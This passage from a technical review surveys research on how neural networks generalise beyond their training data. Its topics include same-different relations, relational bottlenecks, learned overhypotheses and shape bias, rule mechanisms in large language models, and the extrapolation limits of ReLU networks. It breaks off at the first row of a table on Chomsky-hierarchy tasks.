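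When Kim and colleagues gave a network each pattern in a separate channel, the sameness task became easy. That network was also feedforward, so their results do not show that feedforward networks cannot compare objects. The difficulty was in separating the objects first, which they suspect brains do through attention and other feedback processes. Funke and colleagues note that other researchers nevertheless cited the work for the broader claim that feedforward networks cannot learn same-different relations. Results from deeper networks soon contradicted that claim. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that residual networks (ResNets), which have many layers and connections that skip some of them, exceed 99% accuracy on the basic task with two outline shapes, while the shallower AlexNet stays at chance.

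Those high scores came from new shapes of the same type as the training shapes. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers trained convolutional networks on one type of outline and tested them on others. According to the summary in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), the networks were usually right about shapes that resembled the training shapes, such as irregular polygons, and often wrong about lines and arrows. Even a 152-layer ResNet scored at chance on lines. The networks had learned to compare certain kinds of shape without learning a relation that applied to all of them.

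Baker, Garrigan and colleagues (2023), in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, reached a similar result with AlexNet and a ResNet, both pretrained on ImageNet. After further training to judge whether two shapes were the same, the networks were close to chance on new shapes, while people learned the relation from a few examples and applied it fully. The researchers also trained networks to judge which of two polygons had more sides. The networks learned this for polygons with three to five sides but were at chance for six to ten, while people had no trouble with either range. However, the researchers made the 20,000 pictures for the sameness task from only 20 shapes. A network can do well on such data by learning about those 20 shapes, so its failure on new ones may be due more to the low diversity of the data than to the architecture.

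### What pretraining changed

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) tested more kinds of pretraining in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, starting each from random weights, ImageNet pretraining or CLIP pretraining. The four types of object were random squiggles, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of real things. They trained each network on 1,200 objects of one type, then tested it on new objects of all four.

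Networks trained on squiggles from random weights performed at chance even on new squiggles. With CLIP pretraining, both architectures were nearly perfect on new objects of the type used in training. The table gives the CLIP transformer's median accuracy over five runs.

| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Textured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
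| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Textured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The same pretrained network thus learned either a very general relation or a narrow one, depending on the objects it trained on. Tartaglini and colleagues found that transformers tend to compare colour and texture when they can. This shortcut works on photographs but not on squiggles, which differ only in shape. A network that trains on squiggles has to compare shapes, which also works on photographs.

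The success was not entirely reliable, since in one of the five runs the transformer trained on squiggles did much worse on the other types. CLIP had also very probably learned from many photographs and written characters, so only the squiggles were certain to be new to it. Networks trained on photographs did no better than guessing when tested on squiggles, which were less familiar objects. But pretraining must have supplied much of what the task requires, because linear probes on the transformer's CLIP features reached 80% to 100% on new objects of the training type without further training of the transformer itself.

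Meta-learning can also improve generalisation, even without pretraining. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) trained the small convolutional networks of Kim and colleagues on ten types of shape, including those from Puebla and Bowers, with no pretraining. With ordinary training on all ten types, the networks mostly stayed at chance. The researchers then divided the same data into short episodes, each with four to ten labelled pictures of one type for practice and three more for testing. This method, a form of meta-learning, searches for starting weights that let a network answer well on the test pictures after a little practice.

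With this method, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on new pictures of all ten types. Gupta and colleagues then withheld one type at a time. Accuracy on the withheld type was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten, and lower but still above chance for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Because the architecture and data were unchanged, the original failure does not show that small convolutional networks cannot learn the relation. However, the scores are not directly comparable with those of Puebla and Bowers, because the episodes let a network practise on a few labelled pictures of a type before it is scored.

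All these experiments used image classifiers or encoders, most of them small by current standards, so the results are much better evidence about what caused the early failures than about what current multimodal models can do.

### Rules withheld from training

Intelligence tests use many relations besides sameness. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid with one picture missing, works out the rules that govern the rows, and picks the picture that completes the grid. In 2018, Barrett and colleagues released a large computer-generated set of such puzzles, along with a network that compares the pictures in pairs. Some versions of their test withhold certain rules from training, and many networks have since done well on the trained rules but poorly on the withheld ones.

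Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, point out that a test puzzle in this design can combine a withheld rule with familiar ones, so a network may find the answer from the familiar rules alone. They therefore created a simpler task in which each row of three pictures follows a single rule. A rule applies a relation to an attribute, as in "constant shape", where all three pictures show the same shape while other attributes vary.

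In each run, the researchers withheld five of the 40 rules and trained networks to identify which of the other 35 governed a row. They then tested each network by showing it a sample row that followed a withheld rule and two more rows, only one of which followed the same rule. They counted the row with features closer to the sample's as the network's choice. Guessing would be right half the time.

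Shang and colleagues tested four architectures: a ResNet, a vision transformer, Barrett and colleagues' network and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). All four did better than chance, and SCL made the fewest errors. It analyses different attributes with one shared module, much as Mitchell and Bowers's network treats different words alike. If the module learns what "constant" means for the number of objects, it can apply that to their shape. The other three networks had particular trouble extending arithmetic rules to new attributes, although among the rules they had trained on, they identified the arithmetic ones more accurately than the logical ones.

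The researchers also gave the task to 25 people, using questions about 13 pairs of rules. The people's average error was 0.270, and SCL's was 0.268 on the same questions when its training had included neither rule in the pair. The standard errors were about 0.04, so the near-exact match is partly luck. But SCL also tended to make more errors on the pairs that people found harder (rank correlation 0.62), and people took longer on the pairs where SCL made more errors (0.90). The other architectures did not reproduce the human pattern.

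This comparison is fairer than most, but the people and the network were still not on equal terms. SCL had trained on many rows that followed the other 35 rules, while the people had no training on the task. But Shang and colleagues acknowledge that people may have come across similar rules in everyday life.

The withheld rules were also only partly new, because a network that never trained on "constant shape" could still train on "constant number" and on other rules about shape. The test is therefore more like the one with familiar vehicles at unfamiliar angles than a test with a completely new relation.

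A completely new relation might be much harder. During training, the features of the withheld rules moved increasingly into the about 35 directions that best described the training rules. This helped to separate the withheld rules, presumably because they resembled the training rules. A relation that differed in ways these directions don't capture could become harder to detect. Sorscher and colleagues' geometric formula predicted the errors well for all four networks, but using it as the training objective for SCL gave no significant improvement.

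### Passing on only comparisons

SCL's shared module encourages a network to treat attributes alike. A stricter design prevents the part of the network that learns rules from receiving any information about individual objects. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such networks and defines a relational bottleneck as any mechanism that lets only relations between objects pass from perception to reasoning. This suits tasks in which the only relevant information in the input is how objects compare. To recognise an ABA pattern, for instance, a network needs only information about which items match.

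The simplest of these networks is CoRelNet. Suppose its input is a picture of a dog, a picture of a cat and the same picture of the dog again. An encoder first turns each picture into a list of numbers, say (1, 0) for the dog and (0, 1) for the cat. CoRelNet then builds a table that compares every pair of pictures by their inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products. The dog compared with itself gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, and compared with the cat gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.

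| | First picture | Second picture | Third picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second picture | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third picture | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Finally, a second network, the decoder, takes this table as input and gives the answer. It never receives the dog's or the cat's own numbers. Now suppose the pictures show a plane, a car and the same plane, which the encoder turns into (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The inner products are the same as before, so a decoder that has learned to answer "ABA" for dogs and cats must give the same answer for planes and cars.

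The bottleneck lets a rule carry over to new objects only if the encoder gives those objects clearly different vectors. If it encoded two unfamiliar animals as (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their inner product would be 0.96, and the decoder would probably treat them as identical.

An earlier design, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), processes objects one at a time and stores them in a memory. It compares each new object with the stored ones, but passes on only an abstract code attached to the best match. In one experiment, researchers trained seven architectures on identity rules using only 5 of 100 objects and tested them on the other 95. Only the ESBN generalised well. It can learn some relational patterns from as few as four examples, while similar memory networks without a bottleneck need roughly ten times as much training data as the ESBN.

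The ESBN also learned to count somewhat like children do. It learned the numbers up to four gradually, then learned higher ones quickly once it could count to five. A transformer took about the same time to learn each number, and a recurrent network took longer for each successive number.

A component that compares objects is not enough to produce these gains. The Relation Network also compares objects in pairs, but it does so with a general-purpose network, which can let details of the objects through. Kim and colleagues trained one to judge sameness on coloured shapes, leaving out one of the twelve combinations of colour and shape each time. On average, it failed to generalise to the missing combination, even though both the colour and the shape had appeared in training. An inner product prevents this kind of overfitting because it discards the objects' details.

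The bottleneck's main drawback follows from the same property. A decoder that receives only comparisons can detect that two zebras match but cannot identify them as zebras, because it has no information about stripes. Tartaglini and colleagues make this objection, saying that architectures with a built-in relational bias gain on relational tasks at the expense of other visual tasks. Some restrictions come from the particular designs. An inner product is the same in either order, so CoRelNet's comparisons cannot express that one object is larger than another. The Abstractor, a later network, solves this by giving each object two lists of numbers, one for each side of the comparison. It can also compare objects in several respects at once, which Webb and colleagues say the original ESBN and CoRelNet cannot do.

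Human reasoning depends on what things are as well as how they relate, so Webb and colleagues suggest a softer bottleneck that lets some information about individual objects through. They acknowledge that large language models, which have no such bottleneck, can match college students on various analogy problems, but only after training on far more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime.

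## Whether a learner can acquire its own inductive bias

A relational bottleneck helps a network handle new objects because engineers built a suitable bias into it. A learner might instead acquire a bias from experience, by working out what its known categories have in common and expecting the same of new ones. Nelson Goodman called a belief of this kind an overhypothesis. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) turned the idea into a mathematical model.

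In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that each held either only black marbles or only white ones. They then draw a single black marble from a new bag. They could infer little from one marble alone, but because every earlier bag held only one colour, they can conclude that the other marbles in this bag are black too. This conclusion is a hypothesis about one bag. It rests on the overhypothesis that every bag holds marbles of a single colour, which concerns bags in general and limits the hypotheses worth considering about a new one.

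### Learning about one bag and about bags in general

The model learns at both levels at once. At the lower level, each bag has a list of colour proportions, θ. For a bag with 60% black and 40% white marbles, θ is (0.6, 0.4), and each draw is a random pick from these proportions. At the higher level, the proportions of all the bags come from a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to lists of proportions and has two parameters:

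- The base distribution β is the average mix of colours across the whole stack.
- The concentration α controls how closely each bag resembles that average. If α is small, nearly every bag is close to a single colour, and β determines how many bags are mostly black. If α is large, every bag has roughly the same mix as the stack.

The learner infers α and β from the marbles it has seen. For given values of α and β, if b of the n marbles drawn from a new bag are black, the expected proportion of black marbles in that bag is

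(α × β_black + b) / (α + n)

The table applies this formula to a single black marble, so b and n are both 1.

| What the learner believes about bags | α | β for black | Expected proportion of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each holds one colour, and half are black | 0.02 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Only its starting assumptions | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| All are mixed, with about a quarter black | 10 | 0.25 | 32% |

A learner that cannot update α and β stays in the middle row whatever the earlier bags held. Kemp and colleagues tested such a learner, and it predicted 75%, while their full model predicted 99% after ten all-black and ten all-white bags. People make similar distinctions. In an earlier experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unknown island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for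 obesity, often explaining that weight varies within a tribe and skin colour does not.

An overhypothesis can also apply to colours the learner has never seen. Suppose the marble from the new bag is green. Someone who believes each bag holds one colour will expect a bag of green marbles, but someone who believes each bag is either all black or all white will have no idea what to expect. The model can make the first inference because the researchers allowed for more colours than appear in its data. With α at 0.02 and β for green at only 0.01, the formula still gives 98% green. However, the model assumes that the learner recognises green as a colour.

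The model also predicts which data teach an overhypothesis best. With 64 marbles to show, a teacher could draw 32 from each of two bags, two from each of 32 bags, or one from each of 64. The first choice gives precise knowledge of two bags but little about bags in general, and the last gives no information about variation within a bag. Two marbles from each of 32 bags work best, so adding categories helps more than adding examples of the same ones.

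To infer α, the learner needs some prior expectation about it. Kemp and colleagues supply this expectation as a third level with one parameter, which they fix in advance, and report that its exact value makes little difference to the pattern of results. They suggest adding levels until the top one is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. The model therefore acquires a strong bias by starting from a weaker one. The no-free-lunch theorem applies to learned biases too, so the acquired bias helps only to the extent that new bags resemble old ones. If the next bag comes from a different stack with mixed colours, a learner with a small α will make confident but wrong predictions about it.

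### Teaching children to generalise by shape

By the age of two, children tend to extend a new name to objects of the same shape, whatever their colour or texture. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested whether this shape bias can be learned. Eight children, 17 months old at the start, came to the laboratory once a week for seven weeks to play with toys that had made-up names such as "zup" and "dax". Each of the four names covered two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures.

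The researchers then held up one of the trained objects, named it, and asked the child to find another. The three choices were new objects, each matching the named one in shape, colour or texture alone. This tested first-order generalisation, which needs knowledge of one category. A week later they repeated the task with new names and objects to test second-order generalisation, which needs an overhypothesis. A second experiment added two control groups, again of eight children each.

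| Training | First-order test | Second-order test |
|---|---|---|
| Names for pairs with the same shape | 88% | 70% |
| None | 36% | 34% |
| Names for pairs with the same shape (second experiment) | 66% | 65% |
| The same pairs without names (second experiment) | 62% | 32% |
| Names for pairs with the same colour or texture (second experiment) | 67% | 34% |

The figures are percentages of shape choices, except the 67%, which counts choices by the colour or texture that defined the trained category. Guessing would give 33%. The group that learned names for two colour-based and two texture-based categories did learn those categories, but no single property defined all four, so they could not support an overhypothesis.

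The training also seemed to help outside the laboratory. In the first experiment, parents reported that trained children learned an average of 41 new object names in eight weeks, compared with 14 for untrained children. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned. The samples were small, but the second experiment repeated the main result, and its control groups made the same number of visits as the trained group. Four toy categories probably did not create the bias from nothing, because most of the first nouns children learn each refer to things of similar shape. The training may have strengthened this pattern in the words they already knew.

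The group without names did not acquire the shape bias, which is a problem for Kemp and colleagues' model. The model predicts that those children should have acquired it if they understood which objects belonged together. Smith and colleagues infer that names are crucial. Kemp and colleagues suggest that, without names, the children may not have realised that each pair was a category. Telling the children that two objects are "the same kind of thing", without naming them, would help decide between these explanations.

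### The same bias in small networks

In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) gave neural networks similar training. Their simplest network had 60 inputs, 20 each for an object's shape, colour and texture, and one hidden layer of 30 units. It learned to name objects from categories defined by shape. For the second-order test, the researchers presented a new object and three possible matches. The network's choice was the match whose hidden-layer activity was most similar to that of the new object.

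Before training, this network chose the shape match 35% of the time. After training on just three examples of each of four categories, it did so 80% of the time. A small convolutional network, which had to learn from images, reached 75% after six examples of each of eight categories. The training data determined which bias the convolutional network acquired. When the names depended on colour instead, the same kind of network acquired a colour bias from just three examples of each of two categories.

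The simplest network had an advantage because its inputs already separated shape from colour and texture, so it only had to learn to give the shape inputs more weight. Each new shape was also a new pattern over familiar inputs, so it lay largely within what Marcus called the training space. The convolutional network had to find shape in the pixels, which makes its result more convincing. Both networks still depended on a built-in bias, since a penalty on large weights was critical when the training set was small.

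In these networks, first-order generalisation needed less data than second-order generalisation, which fits Smith and colleagues' view that children learn particular categories first and the general pattern afterwards. Kemp and colleagues' model predicts that a learner can also acquire the general pattern first. If a learner draws two marbles from each of 32 bags and most pairs are mixed, it can be fairly sure that bags in general are mixed while knowing little about any one bag.

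However, the order of learning is weak evidence of abstraction. Jian and Manning reported that the language model GPT-2 learned to distinguish some classes of verbs before it learned how verbs within a class differ, and took this as a sign that it learns abstractions first. In *Exemplars in Disguise*, Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026) applied the same criteria to simulated learners that only memorised each verb's statistics and had no knowledge of classes. One appeared to learn the classes first in 85% of runs. Another appeared to learn either the classes or the differences within them first, depending on how strongly it reacted to single observations.

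### A test on invented nouns

*Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) looks for overhypotheses in transformers trained to predict the next word. The models had 3.4, 10 and 25.6 million parameters, which is very small for language models. They trained on sentences containing invented words, such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi" is a shape, "zeppo" a colour and "frell" a texture. Each corpus had 32 nouns, with 12 to 16 examples per noun. A noun always appeared with the same shape word, while its colour and texture words varied.

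Cacioli made eight versions of the corpus to test other explanations. One scrambled the regularity so that shape was no longer the stable property across nouns. Others removed the nouns, inserted random words, or made all the property words equally frequent. Cacioli trained each of the three model sizes five times on each version, for a total of 120 runs.

In the first-order test, the models always chose the right shape word for a trained noun over another shape word. In the second-order test, with nouns absent from training, accuracy on the regular corpus was 51.8%, 51.6% and 51.0% for the three model sizes, where guessing would give 50%. The models did no worse on the scrambled corpus, and using a quarter or half of the text made no difference. Cacioli also fitted Kemp and colleagues' model to the corpora, which gave an α of 0.005 for the regular corpus and 0.78 for the scrambled one, so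 the regularity could be learned from the regular corpus. Cacioli concluded that the transformers failed because of a limitation in how they learn.

The main test does not support this conclusion, because no learner could have passed it. It presented a new noun without any example and asked which of two shapes went with it. An overhypothesis implies that all zulls share a shape, but not which shape. The test is like asking for the colour of the marbles in a new bag before drawing one. Kemp and colleagues' model would also score at chance, unless one of the shapes was more common overall. The transformers would therefore have scored at chance whether or not they had acquired an overhypothesis.

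A smaller experiment came closer to the marbles example. Cacioli gave the models one sentence about a new noun, "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", and then tested them on "zull". The correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among the models' predictions. But when the test used a different new noun after the same sentence, the word rose almost as far, to 4.33. The models had apparently become more likely to repeat "sallo" without connecting it to zulls.

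Even this result has another explanation. A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of numbers, called an embedding, which it adjusts during training. The new nouns had never appeared in training, so their embeddings were untrained. Cacioli found that the models' internal activity was almost identical for all of these nouns, and that replacing their embeddings with those of trained nouns removed the problem. A model that cannot distinguish "zull" from another new noun will treat them alike even if it has learned that each noun has its own shape.

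Another of Cacioli's tests gives better evidence of shallow learning. In one corpus, some nouns had a stable texture instead of a stable shape. The models predicted the texture word 98% to 100% of the time when the test included the usual sentence frame, but only 14% to 24% when it gave the noun alone. They may have relied on the frame, or they may have defaulted to shape words, which suited most of the corpus. Either way, they did not use what they had learned about the noun to decide which property mattered.

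### Rules inside a large language model

Much larger transformers can apply an abstract rule to arbitrary words. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter model Llama3-70B on the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's experiment with infants. Each problem gave two complete examples and an unfinished third, all made of random English tokens. The model completed the third example correctly in 95% of the problems.

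The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible. They focused on attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another, and found three groups:

1. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens within an example and mark the last one by its role, A or B.
2. Heads in the middle layers use the roles in the complete examples to predict which role comes next.
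3. Heads in the later layers find the token that has this role in the unfinished example, and the model outputs it.

To find heads that represent roles, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts in which the same token had different roles. The final "ga", for instance, has role A in "ga na ga" and role B in "na ga ga". They copied a head's activity from one prompt into the other. If the model then answered as though the other rule applied, that head must have carried information about the role. When they disabled the heads with the strongest effects, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling other heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost all of them were off.

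The activity of the first two groups also contained some information about the specific tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract. Still, nobody had designed these heads to represent roles. The transformer architecture may have made them easier to learn, because attention compares tokens by inner products and keeps what it compares separate from what it retrieves. The model had also learned from a very large amount of text. Studying one trained model cannot show how much each factor contributed.

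### What makes the mechanism appear

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch to test whether a learner can acquire its own inductive bias. Each prompt contains one complete example and an unfinished second one, such as "tok13 tok49 tok13 tok7 tok2". The first example follows the pattern ABA, so the right answer is "tok7". If it had followed ABB, the answer would be "tok2". The standard network was a transformer with the GPT-2 Small design, which has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters.

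A network could answer correctly without representing the rule separately from the tokens, so the researchers measured what they call the flip rate. They recorded the network's activity at the third token, where the two rules first differ, and averaged it separately over 1,000 ABA and 1,000 ABB prompts. Both sets used the same tokens in the same proportions, so the difference between the averages should reflect only the rule.

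They then took a new ABA prompt, subtracted the ABA average from the activity at the third token, and added the ABB average, leaving the prompt unchanged. If the network represents the rule the same way for all tokens, its answer should change from "tok7" to "tok2". The flip rate is the percentage of prompts on which the answer changes to the one the other rule requires. The researchers compared most conditions at the point when accuracy first reached 95%.

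| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 2 rules, 50 tokens | 0% |
| 2 rules, 100 tokens | 5% |
| 2 rules, 500 tokens or more | Close to 100% |
| 10 rules, 100 tokens | 95% |

The networks trained on 100 tokens and two rules answered correctly, so they must have relied on something other than the rule-like mechanism, probably statistics about particular tokens. With much longer training, the flip rate rose sharply for the smallest vocabularies too, so low diversity delayed the rule-like mechanism but did not prevent it.

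The researchers also varied how well a token's identity predicted its role. When every token could be either A or B, the flip rate was 98%. When half the tokens appeared only as A in training and the other half only as B, the rate fell to nearly zero, although the networks still answered ordinary test prompts correctly. Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so tokens that had appeared only as A now appeared as B, and vice versa. Networks trained on 100 tokens with fixed roles failed this test, but networks trained on larger vocabularies passed.

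The tokens in this out-of-distribution test were familiar and only their roles were new, so passing it does not show that a network can apply the rule to a token that never appeared in training. One other condition probably did involve new tokens, because its 200 training prompts, each containing four different tokens, left out at least 92% of the 10,000-token vocabulary. Those networks learned their training prompts but failed on new ones, which could be due to the small number of prompts, untrained embeddings, or both.

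### Whether data matter more than architecture

Li and Webb conclude that rule-like mechanisms arise mainly from data diversity, not architecture. They removed three features of the transformer in turn, including the inner products in its attention, and the average flip rate stayed between 90% and 100%. A multilayer perceptron they trained, which has no attention, had a flip rate of 100%. Fixing the tokens' roles lowered the flip rate in much the same way for both networks.

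Other work also suggests that diversity in the training data matters. del Río, Raymond-Sáez and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, trained a transformer to name the shapes of objects in pictures, leaving out some combinations of shape and colour. With eight colours in training, it almost always failed on the missing combinations, and adding more pictures with the same colours did not help. Increasing the number of colours to 216 raised accuracy on those combinations by up to 89 percentage points. Even with a quarter of the pictures, a network trained on more colours did far better than the eight-colour one.

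But the evidence does not show that data generally matters more than architecture. Li and Webb compared the modified networks using 10,000 tokens, where the standard transformer already had a flip rate of 100%, so any advantage it had might appear only with less diverse data. Even with 10,000 tokens, the perceptron needed about 40,000 training steps to reach full accuracy, twice as many as the transformer.

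The perceptron also had some helpful structure. It used the same embedding for a token at every position and again when producing the answer, so whatever it learned about "tok7" in one position was available in the others. The networks in Marcus's argument, by contrast, had to learn each output separately. The result therefore shows that attention is unnecessary for this task, but shared weights may still be needed.

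Model size also mattered. Li and Webb trained a two-layer transformer with about half a million parameters on the 50-token vocabulary. When its accuracy converged, its flip rate was 96%, compared with 0% for the 12-layer network on the same task. They suggest that the small network lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut. Changing the network's size, which is part of its design, had almost as large an effect as increasing the vocabulary from 50 tokens to 500.

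*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that architecture matters. In-context learning means using examples in the prompt without changing any weights. The researchers trained networks on sequences of eight labelled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth for the network to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could either memorise the labels or look for a matching character earlier in the sequence. The test used characters absent from training and assigned their labels at random for each sequence, so only looking for a match could work.

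Transformers learned to do this when the training data contained many rare characters and was bursty, meaning that the same character tended to appear several times within a sequence. As the number of training characters rose from 100 to 1,600, performance on new characters improved, but memory for the trained labels got worse. A skewed distribution, with a few common characters and many rare ones, let one network both handle new characters and remember the trained labels. Word frequencies in natural languages have a similar skew.

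Chan and colleagues then gave the same data to recurrent networks that matched the transformers in depth and number of parameters. They tried many training settings, but these networks never did better than chance on new characters. The transformers also failed when the data lacked burstiness or variety, so both the architecture and the data were necessary. Li and Webb's perceptron received the whole prompt at once. They did not test recurrent networks, which have to carry earlier items forward in memory.

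Diverse training data and built-in bias can therefore partly replace each other. With its built-in bottleneck, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network needed only five objects to learn identity rules. A standard transformer trained on two rules needed a vocabulary of hundreds of tokens to develop a rule-like mechanism by the time it had learned the task. The choice of architecture may matter little when varied data are plentiful, but it matters more when examples are few.

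### Why the two 2026 results differ

Cacioli's models seemed unable to acquire an overhypothesis, while Li and Webb's acquired a general rule. The most important difference between the studies is that Li and Webb's prompts always contained an example of the rule and the token needed for the answer, but Cacioli's main test contained no example of the new category. The chance-level scores on Cacioli's test therefore do not conflict with Li and Webb's result.

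The one-example test is more comparable, but it used words with untrained embeddings, while nearly all of Li and Webb's successes involved familiar tokens. Chan and colleagues' characters were new, yet the transformer could tell them apart because a trained image encoder gave each one distinct features. A new word has no such features if the model treats it as a single unknown symbol. Large language models partly avoid this problem by splitting unfamiliar words into familiar pieces.

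The training data also favoured different strategies. Cacioli's corpus had 32 nouns, each with a fixed shape, so a model could predict the shape words by memorising 32 pairs. Li and Webb's tokens usually had no fixed role, and when Li and Webb fixed the roles, the flip rate fell to nearly zero. Cacioli acknowledges that the repetitive sentences may have encouraged shortcuts and that models trained on more varied text might not fail.

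A fairer experiment would use thousands of nouns with a few sentences each, grouped by noun so that earlier sentences help to predict later ones. The new nouns would consist of familiar syllables, and each test would give one example first. If a transformer then predicted that another zull would share the first one's shape, but did not predict that shape for an object named by a different new noun, it would have acquired the overhypothesis. If it failed but Kemp and colleagues' model succeeded on the same text, the text must have contained enough information, so the cause would be the transformer or its training.

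## Limits on what neural networks can compute outside their training data

Even with varied data and a helpful bias, a network may fail on new inputs because no choice of weights can represent the right answer. This is easiest to show with numerical functions, where the task is to continue a curve beyond the training data. The same limits apply to a classifier faced with a new animal, because it computes its scores in the same way.

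### Straight lines beyond the data

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines that meet at a corner. The rest of a simple network only multiplies by weights and adds, which creates no new corners. The network's output is therefore piecewise linear, made of straight segments joined at corners. A finite network's output has finitely many corners and continues in a straight line beyond the last one.

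Suppose a network has to learn x² from examples between −1 and 4. Five units can fit this range fairly well:

f(x) = ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2) + 2 ReLU(x − 3)

This equals x² at every whole number from −1 to 4 and is never off by more than 0.25 in between. Above 3, the first unit gives 0 and the others add up to 7x − 12, so at x = 10 the result is 58, but 10² is 100. A larger network can follow the curve with many short segments. If the last segment closely follows x² near 4, where the slope is 8, the network continues along roughly 8x − 16.

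| Input | x² | Five units | Many units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 12.5 | About 12.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | About 24 |
| 10 | 100 | 58 | About 64 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 688 | About 784 |

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with twelve hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. Increasing the number of training examples from 5 to 150 cut the error within that range from 0.399 to 0.052, but raised the number of corners in use only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly helped the network place its corners better, and it contained no information about the curve outside the range.

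Networks built from other kinds of unit fail differently. Networks of sigmoid units level off because each unit's output is bounded. A network of GELUs, which are common in transformers, gave about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000. Rocha and colleagues also cite Kang and colleagues, who found that networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant close to the best single answer for the training data. Similarly, the size and position estimates in Schott and colleagues' experiments stayed too close to the training average.

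A classifier can become overconfident when its scores keep changing linearly outside the training data. Suppose the score for "horse" is 2 points above the score for "cow" at the edge of the training data, and the lead grows by 1 point with each step beyond it in some direction. After ten steps the lead is 12, and the softmax confidence in "horse" rises from 88% to 99.999%. Hein and colleagues showed that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident in this way far from their data, so high confidence does not show that a picture belongs to a known category.

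### How soon the straight line begins

Because a ReLU network's function has finitely many corners, it eventually becomes a straight line in any direction, but perhaps only far beyond the last training example. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a stronger result for two-layer ReLU networks trained to minimise squared error. Along any direction from the origin, the network's slope approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

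The proof assumes an infinitely wide network that starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitely small steps. No real network meets these conditions, so the researchers also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths. Outside the training range, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in their outputs along each direction. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

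The paper also proves that if the true function is linear and the training examples cover every direction from the origin, such a network learns the function everywhere, given enough examples. Coverage matters because a ReLU network's output can change slope where it has no data. If a feature is positive in every training example, the network can fit them all and still have the wrong slope for negative values. In experiments, errors were much larger when the researchers restricted some features to one sign or held one fixed in the training data. Diverse data helped only with functions that the network could extrapolate correctly.

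For other functions, engineers can build the nonlinear step into the network. Suppose a town has two neighbours, 3 and 5 kilometres from the start, and the roads from them to the town are 4 and 1 kilometres long. The two routes are 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 + 1 = 6 kilometres long, and the shortest distance is the smaller sum. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, usually adds up what arrives from the neighbours, so its inner networks must learn to imitate the minimum, which is not linear. When Xu and colleagues built the minimum into the network, the inner networks only had to learn addition, and the whole network extrapolated much better.

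Networks trained to predict how bodies move under gravity extrapolated better to new masses and distances when they were given a term from the gravity formula, even though they could in principle have computed it from their existing inputs. Missing information in the input therefore cannot explain why they failed to extrapolate without the term.

### Strings longer than any in training

A rule such as "write the string backwards" applies to strings of any length. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks of this kind. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500.

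The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the memory they require. To check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, a machine only has to remember "odd so far" or "even so far". To reverse a string, it needs a stack, a growing memory that gives access only to the top item. To duplicate a string, it needs a tape, on which it can move to any position. The researchers tested standard architectures and two recurrent networks (RNNs), one with an added stack and one with an added tape. The table gives the percentage of output symbols that each architecture's best model got right. Guessing gives 50%, or 20% for sorting.

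| Task | Memory needed | Plain RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even number of 1s | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52.0 |
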